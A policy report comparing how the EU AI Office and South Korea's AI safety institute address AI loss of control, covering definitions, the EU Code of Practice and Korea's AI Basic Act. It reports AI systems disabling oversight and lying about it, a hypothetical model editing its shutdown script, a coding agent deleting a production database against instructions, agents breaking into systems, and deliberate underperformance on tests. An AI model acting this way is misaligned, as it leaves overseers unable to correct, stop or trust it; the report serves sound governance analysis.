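# Loss of control in the remits of the Japanese, Korean, Canadian, Singaporean and European AI institutes

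## What loss of control means, and how to tell whether a remit covers it

AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI systems, study their risks and advise governments on them. The British and American governments announced the first two around a summit in November 2023, and other countries followed, as TIME reported. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and France set up or designated institutes between February 2024 and January 2025. The European Union gave similar work to its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission.

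The six bodies have different remits, meaning the work they must do according to law, their founding announcements or their official work programmes. Some must address loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Others deal mainly with harms that AI already causes, such as fraud and disinformation, or with technical standards or national security. Whether a remit covers loss of control depends a good deal on how one interprets the phrase.

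### The definition in the International AI Safety Report

The closest thing to a shared definition of loss of control is in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit. The report describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems, which can do a wide range of tasks, "operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and the EU all have nominees on the panel that advised on the text. The definition doesn't bind any of them, because the panel gave only technical feedback and the report endorses no policy.

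The bar is high. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a code editor, may ignore an instruction and delete a file. That is a reliability failure, and Bengio and colleagues treat such failures separately. Loss of control in their sense needs three things at once:

- **Capabilities.** The system can plan over long stretches, deceive the people who monitor it, recognise a test as a test, or copy itself to other machines.
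- **Propensity.** It tends to use those capabilities against its overseers. Somebody may have directed it to, but the commoner worry is that training left it misaligned, with goals that conflict with what its developers intended. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot.
- **Opportunity.** People have deployed it where it can do damage. An agent with access to cloud servers has openings that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

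By February 2026 researchers had seen parts of this in laboratories. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of that date could not yet sustain all of this over time in the real world, though the relevant capabilities were improving. They found that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think even human extinction is plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

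An institute can work on any of these conditions without using the phrase "loss of control". For instance, advice to companies on which permissions to give an AI agent bears directly on opportunity.

### Handing over decisions and resisting oversight

All of the above concerns active loss of control, in which a system behaves in ways that undermine oversight. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they no longer steer important decisions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and strong trust in the systems' judgement among the causes of passive loss of control. Even if no system resists oversight, a bank, a hospital and a ministry could each delegate work to AI for sensible reasons and find years later that nobody has the skill or the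 staff to take it back.

There is some evidence for the first steps of such a process. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Both findings concern individual skill and attention, and Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that such effects could lead to a society that cannot regain control of its own decisions.

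The distinction matters for institutes because the remedies barely overlap. A testing body can look for deception or sabotage in a model. It can do much less about gradual delegation, where the remedies are measures such as procurement rules and professional training, which other parts of government usually control. A third case falls between these two. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it.

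### Degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for strategic deception, looked for an agreed definition of loss of control and did not find one. Some writers require an AI more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some write about control and others about oversight, and they disagree on whether lost control can be regained. Definitions from older industries did not help either, because in aviation the phrase can mean an aircraft's deviation from its flight path, and in the nuclear sector it can mean mislaid radioactive material.

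So they turned to scenarios, and found 40 in 130 works that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions. Only 12 of these were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They sorted the 12 by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and proposed three degrees. *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. *Strict loss of control* is permanent and of maximal severity, such as human extinction, which is where four of the 12 scenarios ended.

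The scheme is rougher than its two-axis graph suggests, because Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. The graph in effect ranks scenarios by cost. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control, about $1.4 billion, is a threshold from a 2011 American assessment of national-level events, adjusted for inflation. A loss of that size would be far more serious for Singapore than for the United States. Stix and colleagues also exclude gradual human disempowerment as too uncertain, which removes most of passive loss of control.

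Stix and colleagues' comparison of the two definitions with the broadest consensus behind them is still valid. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report required "no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues applied both definitions to a real incident in which a coding system wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It counts as loss of control under the EU definition but not under the Report's. They also asked whether the 2025 wording included cases where recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The 2026 edition does include cases where regaining control is "extremely costly".

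The term is used both narrowly and broadly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it is narrow and reserves emergency planning for catastrophic cases. A chatbot that gets round a guardrail is already a loss of control event on the broad reading in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), and a policy practitioner interviewed for that paper called the term "poorly defined to date". Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) advises that any law or policy using the phrase should specify which degree of loss of control it means. The governments behind the institutes did not specify this in their common texts.

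### From Bletchley to the International Network

Representatives of 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023), they warned of substantial risks from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means making a system pursue what people intend. They also covered fairness, bias and privacy, accepted that national approaches might differ, and resolved to support an international network of research on AI safety.

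At the next summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea. They commended the creation of safety institutes and declared an ambition to link them, but did not mention loss of control. The following day, a larger group of ministers was more specific, recognising severe risks from a model's capability or propensity "to evade human oversight", including through deception or self-replication without human approval. Their statement is reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

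The International Network of AI Safety Institutes followed in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not joined the Seoul statement, while Germany and Italy had joined it but were not founding members of the network. The network's mission statement lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its four areas of work (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

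In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the same ten members and the United Kingdom as coordinator. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The official explanation, in the UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, was that the science of measurement had to keep pace with the technology.

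In order of date, the six bodies are these:

- **Japan's institute (February 2024).** The public IT agency IPA houses the secretariat, and 12 ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part. The overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) gives neither a budget nor a headcount.
- **The EU AI Office (May 2024).** It belongs to the European Commission.
- **Singapore's institute (May 2024).** The government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University for the role.
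- **Canada's institute (November 2024).** The federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada hosts it. Wikipedia's entry *Artificial intelligence safety institute* puts its budget at C$50 million over five years, or about C$10 million a year.
- **South Korea's institute (November 2024).** Its host is the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory.
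- **France's INESIA (31 January 2025).** The full name translates as National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security steers it jointly with the economy ministry.

### Reading a remit at four levels

All six governments or institutions signed up to the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, so those texts cannot explain why the remits differ. The evidence has to come from each body's own documents, which fall into four levels.

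A law is the strongest evidence of an institute's remit, because it creates duties that outlast a minister or a director. A founding announcement, often only a few paragraphs long, records what the government wanted at the launch. A work programme, which may be an annual plan or just a list of working groups, shows how staff are meant to spend their time, and published research shows how they spent some of it. Research is the best guide to what an institute actually does, but a poor guide to what it is obliged to do, because a line of papers can stop when two or three people leave.

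At each level, loss of control gets one of three marks:

| Mark | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Named | The phrase itself, or a plain statement that people may lose control of AI systems |
| Covered under other words | Part of the mechanism: evading oversight, deceiving testers, resisting shutdown, self-replication, misaligned goals |
| Absent | Neither of these, even if the text refers to "safety", "trustworthiness" or "human oversight" in general |

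The last row is deliberately strict because almost every AI policy contains those general words, which apply as readily to a biased hiring tool as to an agent that hides its actions. Over-reliance on AI counts only where the concern is that people could no longer take decisions back, and then it counts as passive loss of control.

Under these rules, the Bletchley Declaration covers loss of control in other words, though its phrase "issues of control" comes very close to naming it. The Seoul ministerial statement covers the risk more fully. The risk is absent from the Seoul statement of intent, the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and the Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024). In the joint statement, the members ask that assessments be transparent and reproducible, among other things, but don't settle which risks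 to assess.

The Network's mission statement leaves room for work on loss of control. It provides for research on the "risks and capabilities of advanced AI systems", which is wide enough for almost anything. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that, after a meeting in Seoul in 2026, members planned to give particular attention to agentic capabilities. The Seoul ministers had raised agents in the same paragraph as oversight evasion. Tests of agents may concern only ordinary reliability, so one has to look at what they measure to tell whether they cover loss of control.

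An institute's text may also omit loss of control for innocent reasons. Some remits are deliberately open. The Japan AI Safety Institute, for example, describes its scope as flexible and responsive to global trends. The term is also new. Stix and colleagues found that most of the works they reviewed did not use it, even though dozens contained scenarios that fitted it, and a founding text from early 2024 may have been written before the term was in common use. Translation can also obscure the wording, because several of the six institutes write first in Japanese, Korean or French. Absence at a single level therefore proves little. It is harder to explain when loss of control is missing from all four levels over several years, particularly if the institute's remit was broad enough to allow the work.

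A single mention of loss of control in a press release is weak evidence that an institute's remit covers it. An institute can add an item to a list of risks without committing a budget, a team or a deadline to it. If the term isn't defined, the institute could keep its promise by testing whether chatbots respect their guardrails, which would count as work on Deviation on Apollo Research's scale. The evidence is stronger if the work programme also includes the risk and assigns people to it, and stronger still if the institute publishes a test that a model could fail by evading oversight.

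## Loss of control in the rules enforced by the EU AI Office

The European Union goes furthest of the six in regulating loss of control. Companies that put the most capable AI models on the European market must assess and reduce the risk of losing control of them, and the AI Office can fine those that don't. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act creates these duties, a paragraph in the Act's preamble describes the risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice names loss of control and sets out what companies should do about it.

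### Recital 110 and Article 55

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act covers loss of control without using the term. It explains what legislators meant by systemic risk, the kind of risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page repeats the Bletchley Declaration's phrase "unintended issues of control" and also includes models that copy themselves or train other models. These risks appear in a long list with biological weapons, cyberattacks, bias and disinformation. A recital is an explanatory paragraph at the start of an EU law. It creates no duties, but officials and courts use it to interpret the articles that do.

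Article 55 applies to providers of these models, meaning the companies that develop them and put them on the market. The first criterion for picking out the models is the amount of computation used in training, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, estimated that about 33 models exceeded it in July 2025. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) summarises what their providers must do:

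- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately looking for weaknesses and ways to misuse it;
- assess systemic risks and reduce them;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Recital 114 adds that providers should run the evaluations especially before a model's first release (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Recital 114*). These duties also cover models released under an open licence. They have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, while providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

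Article 55 doesn't single out any particular risk. A provider could establish that its model wouldn't help people build bombs or hack computers without ever checking whether the model would resist being switched off. Companies that sign the Code of Practice must check for this too.

### The entry in the Code of Practice

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, which the EU published on 10 July 2025. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies may use other means to show that they comply with the Act, though Soder and Prović expected those that do so to face closer scrutiny. Adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

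The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must always assess all four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its guide to the chapter.

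The Code defines loss of control as a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Its drafters added a list of possible causes: misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, and a model's creation of other AI systems without human involvement.

They also listed sources of systemic risk in general, and these fall under much the same three headings as the conditions in the International AI Safety Report. The following entries bear most directly on control:

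| Heading | Entries that bear on control |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Operating autonomously; planning over long periods; deceiving people; recognising an evaluation; evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research |
| Propensities | Misalignment with human intent or values; using capabilities in harmful ways; disregard for the law; harmful resistance to goal modification; power-seeking; colluding with other AI systems |
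| Affordances and context | Access to tools, computing power or critical infrastructure; the level of human oversight; weak security around the model |

The word "reliably" makes the definition broad enough to cover the coding system that wiped a production database. But in cases of doubt, signatories should interpret the list of risks in light of the probability and severity of harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a significant impact on the Union market. One deleted database would hardly qualify, though a tendency to delete databases might if thousands of companies used the model.

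Passive loss of control gets little attention in the Code. Nearly all the causes listed there concern what a model does or is inclined to do, and none concerns people's growing reliance on AI.

For loss of control, a signatory to the Code must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must lie beyond what the signatory's current model can do. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests and for safeguards that might fail. Each company chooses where to set its tiers and justifies its choice to the AI Office.

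The chapter's security rules also treat the model as a possible insider threat. Signatories must guard against a model copying itself out of secure storage or sabotaging the training of other models. They can do this, for instance, by running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

### A model that evades shutdown in a test

Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a new model. During a test, the model learns that an operator is about to shut it down, and it edits the script that would have done so.

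The company first has to work out how the same behaviour could cause serious harm outside the laboratory, such as when an agent with access to cloud servers keeps working after its operator has cancelled the job. It then has to test the model further. Its evaluators need the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the reasoning the model writes out before acting. They also have to reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected the test. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

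Independent evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this if it has shown that the model is no riskier than an earlier, accepted one, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it has to count the lack of outside testing as an extra uncertainty. The company then estimates how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution, but a label such as "moderate" or "critical" is enough.

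If the assessed risk is above the level the company has defined as acceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. It can withhold the model, restrict access or add safeguards, and must then repeat the assessment. Safeguards can create new problems, which the company must disclose. For example, training the model on examples of shutdown evasion may make later instances harder to spot.

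The AI Office gets the results in the Safety and Security Model Report. The report is due by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the company is acting in good faith and the company has submitted an interim report. The company must explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what would overturn that judgement. It must also include all relevant test results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any test run that materially informed its understanding of the risk. These runs would almost certainly include the one in which the model edited the shutdown script.

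The company has to submit a Model Report only if it releases the model, so the Office may never learn about the shutdown script if the company abandons the model after the test. If the company makes the discovery when the model is already on the market, and the finding undermines the reasoning in its existing report, it has to update that report within a "reasonable" time.

Incident reporting wouldn't necessarily fill the gap. A model that evades shutdown in a sealed test has harmed nobody, so the event is at most a near miss, a situation that could have become a serious incident. Signatories must take near misses into account in their own assessments, but they don't have to report each one separately by a deadline. Deadlines apply once real harm occurs:

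| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

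The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved in the incident. The company then updates the Office at least every four weeks and sends a final report, with a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving the incident.

If the company released the model and the Office doubted the company's reasoning, the Office could escalate in steps. It can demand documents and further information under Article 91 and evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards or restrict the model's availability. In extreme cases, the Commission can have the model withdrawn or recalled, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Inadequate safety precautions can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic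 wegen KI-Angriffen*.

The Office's position is weaker while the model is still in testing. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* partly agreed, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but that they become applicable if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market. This reading has not yet been tested in court. The Code requires signatories to manage risks during development too, so they have promised more than the Commission intends to enforce.

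### Staff and contractors

One of the AI Office's six units works on AI safety, and others cover robotics, health and innovation policy, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The Office employed more than 140 people in 2026, over 40 of them in the safety unit. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, gave those figures to the European Parliament after a member asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

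The Office also buys outside expertise. In 2025 it announced a €9,080,000 tender in six lots, described in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Four lots each cover one of the Code's specified risks, including loss of control. The fifth covers sociotechnical risks, and the sixth covers software and infrastructure for testing AI agents.

Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors hold workshops with the Office on each risk to produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds. They adapt public tests and build new ones that only the Commission may see. They also write a standard procedure for assessing risk, brief the Office on new models and incidents, and carry out red teaming on request.

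The Irish Times (2026) found in official records that Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI developments, won a contract to support the Commission's work on loss of control. The contract dates from late 2025 and presumably belongs to the loss-of-control lot. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and EquiStamp, an American company that stress-tests AI for vulnerabilities, also received contracts.

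No figure for the value of Epoch AI's contract has been found. Splitting the tender evenly would give each lot about €1.5 million, but this is only a rough guide because the lots vary in scope. FAR.AI leads the group working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. The contract on sociotechnical risks runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). If the loss-of-control contract has a similar timetable, it was less than a third of the way through by October 2026.

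By then, there was no public sign that this work had produced a test, a threshold or a risk model for loss of control, though the contractors may have done work that hasn't been published. Private tests have an advantage, since developers can't train their models to pass a test they haven't seen. But outsiders can't check whether the tests measure shutdown evasion, deception or only the general competence of agents.

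### The first use of the enforcement powers

From August 2025, providers had duties that the Commission couldn't enforce until its powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission then listed loss of control among the large-scale harms that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

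The Office used the powers before the end of the month, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. It sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, as AFP reported in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Probably fewer companies were asked about safety. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the requests to more than 30 companies were about copyright and training data. A separate set, whose number the Commission hasn't disclosed, covered model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

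In October, the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests for information. On 9 October, Virkkunen had also convened the scientific panel that advises the Office, whose 60 experts include Yoshua Bengio. A request for information comes before formal proceedings and doesn't establish that a company broke the law, although Punto Informatico calls the step an investigation. The Commission was still reviewing replies on 11 October, when Arab 48 reported Virkkunen's view that the EU has enough tools to deal with AI systems that get out of control.

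The Office has so far approached loss of control mainly through cybersecurity. According to cash.ch, it has been checking since August whether companies keep sufficient control of large models and prevent them from launching cyberattacks on their own initiative. Virkkunen said that current risks lie mainly in cybersecurity, and she cited biological weapons and terrorists as more serious future dangers. She suggested that warnings from within the industry about human extinction could be part of its marketing. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because an unauthorised attack by an agent is a failure of control. But a regulator that checked only for cyberattacks would miss a model that deceives its evaluators.

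### Reliance on developers

Critics can fairly object that the Office depends on the companies it supervises. A signatory writes its own safety framework, sets its own risk tiers, runs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and drafts the report. In the shutdown example, a signatory could define the unacceptable tier as evading shutdown in most realistic settings, then approve a model that does so occasionally. To challenge that decision, the Office needs people who can examine the test records, find the weak point and rerun the experiment.

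The AI Office has forty people for 33 models, and the count of models dates from July 2025. Soder and Prović put the Office's technical capacity first among the challenges facing the Code, because legal powers to inspect a model are of little use without staff who know what to look for. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, warned that regulators lack money and lose experts to better-paid jobs in technology companies. He was talking mainly about national authorities, but the AI Office recruits from the same pool of experts.

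The Commission answers that it won't rely on providers' statements alone. It is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, etailment reports. It also has contractors, a scientific panel and, since August 2026, the power to insist on access to models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gives it technical support.

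This is a good answer to the worry about biased test results if the test environments work. The companies' freedom to set their own tiers is harder to deal with. The thresholds that contractors are developing could help by giving the Office its own standard for judging a company's choice. But in September 2026 the Commission was still building the test environments. Until they and the thresholds are ready, the Office has to judge the risk of losing control largely from what developers tell it.

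## South Korea's institute, founded with loss of control in its remit

South Korea's science ministry opened the institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, just south of Seoul. It was to lead the country's research on AI risks "such as abuse and loss of control of the technology", according to The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* (2024). The government had emphasised other things in its first announcements, in May 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol presented the planned institute as a way to protect well-being and democracy, Asia Economy reported. His science minister, quoted in Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024), mentioned chatbots and deepfakes and the need to tell good applications from bad ones.

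### Three kinds of AI risk

In its coverage of the launch, Asia Economy sorted AI risks into three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Technical limitations | Malfunctions, hallucinations (false output presented as fact), bias |
| Loss of control | Autonomous replication, AI weapon systems, superintelligence |
| Human misuse | Harmful information, hacking, deepfakes |

The article mostly covers a press briefing by Kim Myung-joo, the institute's first director, but doesn't attribute the list to him. Before the institute existed, 유, 노 and colleagues at South Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute had already divided the risks in the same way, into technical limits, misuse, and a superintelligence that might escape control and threaten humanity's existence. Two of them, 노 and 조, had moved to the safety institute by the time they wrote *AI 안전의 개념과 범위*, a paper with 유 on what "AI safety"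 should mean.

The examples under loss of control vary in how well they fit the strict standard of the International AI Safety Report. Autonomous replication fits well, because a model that copies itself to other machines is harder to shut down. An AI weapon system fits only if its operators can't stop it. A drone that picks its own targets but stops when ordered is still under human control, though it may be objectionable on other grounds. Superintelligence is a level of ability, and the Report doesn't make it a condition for loss of control.

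The list omits deception, resistance to shutdown and people's gradual dependence on AI. But like the Report, it separates malfunctions from loss of control.

### The AI Basic Act

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, a month after the institute opened, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 12 gives the institute a legal basis. The article's opening words, which the institute quoted in a set of slides (Korea AISI, 2025), concern the protection of people's lives, bodies and property from risks connected with AI. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026) describes the institute's function under the Act as research and analysis of safety risks, together with cooperation. The institute will also oversee assessments of safety and trustworthiness, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

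This purpose is broad enough to cover loss of control, but also a fault in a medical device. The more specific provisions don't settle the matter. Article 1, in CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists the Act's aims as human rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness. Article 2 defines an AI system as one with "various levels of autonomy" but creates no duty to keep it under control. None of the article titles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) contains the word "control".

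Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", is the most likely place for a rule on loss of control. It applies to what the implementing decree calls high-performance AI. The decree's threshold, ten times the EU's, is 10²⁶ operations over the whole of training, as the law firm Cooley (2026) explains. (Lee gives it as operations per second, which would measure a computer's speed, not the size of a training run.) Companies whose AI exceeds the threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout its life and have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, according to ECIPE, a Brussels think tank. They may also have to report the results to the science ministry.

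If a model edited the script meant to shut it down, like the one in the previous section, a Korean developer above the threshold would have to deal with this behaviour if the developer recognised it as a risk. But the duties, as Cooley and ECIPE summarise them, don't require the developer to look for it, whereas the EU's Code of Practice does. The ministry could still close this gap through guidelines.

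The duties had little immediate effect. In January 2026, the government believed no existing model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria, The Korea Herald reported, though newer models may meet them. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or sanctions. After that, a company that ignores an order to correct a violation faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), far below the EU's maximum.

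The Act does require human oversight of "high-impact" AI in areas such as energy, health care and hiring, according to *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, a guide from the compliance software company FairNow. This report doesn't count such general wording as a mention of loss of control. A person who reviews automated loan decisions is exercising oversight, but the requirement isn't aimed at AI that tries to evade the reviewer.

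*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that the computing-power threshold should change because computing power is a poor predictor of risk. It also argues that parliament should amend Article 12 so that the institute can evaluate deployed systems, monitor failures and publish its findings. These powers would help the institute spot agents that exceed their permissions in everyday use. They would help less with a model that can evade shutdown or copy itself, because those abilities need to be discovered before release.

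### The work programme

The institute's programme comes closer to covering loss of control than the Act does. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* commits the institute to identifying risks that need national-level management, and gives two examples from international discussions. One is AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. The other is AI that could circumvent human oversight by bypassing safety mechanisms, deceiving people or replicating itself without explicit human consent. This second example closely follows the Seoul ministerial statement of May 2024.

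This covers much of the mechanism, but only as an example. The institute then promises evaluation frameworks, data sets and tools for AI risks in general, but doesn't assign any of them to oversight evasion. A data set for testing whether a chatbot gives biased answers would meet the commitment just as well as one for testing whether an agent hides its actions from a monitor.

Korea AISI's *AI Safety Research*, which describes its research plans, also lists alignment among long-term risks, along with "strategies for coexistence" and protective mechanisms for future AI. The nearer-term research is on bias, explainability, cybersecurity and deepfakes. Alignment research bears directly on loss of control, but the institute hasn't set out a research question, a method or an expected date for results.

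On its recruitment page, *AISI Career*, Korea AISI asks for experience in benchmarking, red teaming and safety-critical software, including for nuclear systems and health care. Those skills would be useful for testing whether people can keep control of an agent. The institute doesn't ask for specialists in alignment or in deception by models, though it does list reinforcement learning, the training method most relevant to how agents acquire unwanted behaviour.

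### The risk map and other results

The most ambitious project to put the programme into practice is the AI Risk Map, which organises risks by cause, stage and actor. The institute began discussing it with the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, in July 2025, and a Korean delegation presented its progress in Washington that November. IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025) connects the project to "growing concerns over diminishing human control of autonomous systems". This is IST's explanation, and it doesn't establish that the map includes loss of control.

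Sorting by cause and actor could help show who needs to respond. Police and cybersecurity agencies need to act if a model copies itself because a criminal told it to, while the developer has to change the model if it does so because of goals it acquired in training. IST wrote in December 2025 that the map would appear "soon", but by autumn 2026 there was no public sign of it.

IST has relevant expertise. Its *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes monitoring the risk with a method that intelligence agencies call indications and warning. However, the Korean institute does not appear to have taken part in this study. The two organisations planned joint work on AI and national security, which might include loss of control but could equally be about hostile states using AI.

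The institute's work on deepfakes is more firmly established. At the launch, Kim said that South Korea had already budgeted for countermeasures in 2025 and that the institute would run safety evaluations on them. When the science minister, Bae Kyunghoon, visited in October 2025, staff demonstrated deepfake detection and a safety evaluation of AI agents. Asia Economy's *Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyunghoon Visits AI Safety Research Institute* also lists research on future AI risks among the key projects but doesn't describe it.

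*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which the institute published with Singapore's institute, tests whether agents leak confidential data. It is not about loss of control, although agent evaluation seems the best place to look for work on that subject.

The institute also studies the debate about AI safety. For their *AI Safety Forecast Report*, Jang, Choi and colleagues at the institute took 125 news articles from August to October 2025, extracted 232 keywords and mapped 849 links between them. "Risk", "regulation", "standard" and "Anthropic" were among the most central terms. The map may help the institute follow what others are worried about, but it can't show whether a model would deceive its evaluators.

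South Korea is also strong in testing standards, although its main achievement there came from a group other than the institute. The institute's host, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), led work on ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an international standard for testing AI systems that took effect in November 2025. According to ETRI, it covers data quality, bias, deliberately misleading inputs and declining performance over time. ETRI's standards researchers are also editing a standard for red teaming, targeted for December 2027. Red teams could use it to look for oversight evasion, but ETRI describes its scope as vulnerabilities, harmful or biased results and security issues.

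The institute's programme pages and published studies described here include no named project on autonomy, deception or self-replication, and Korean press coverage of its work doesn't mention one. The programme pages are short English summaries, so a project may appear in Korean-language material or unpublished work. Public material shows that the institute regards these behaviours as risks worth assessing, but it has not published a test for them.

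### A guide for companies

At the launch, Kim told reporters that the institute would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency" and would help Korean companies reduce risks that might hold them back in world markets. He had already talked with European officials about possible regulatory exemptions for Korean firms entering the EU. A consortium of 24 companies, universities and other organisations, including Naver, Kakao and KT, joined the institute on its first day.

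In *AI Safety Research Director*, a January 2025 interview with Asia Economy, Kim called himself a "Sherpa" for companies. He announced that the institute would work with LG AI Research, Naver and Kakao to build a system for finding and reducing hidden AI risks. It would also evaluate AI services but keep the results confidential. The institute still offers consulting on foreign regulations, certification and international evaluations, according to Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy*.

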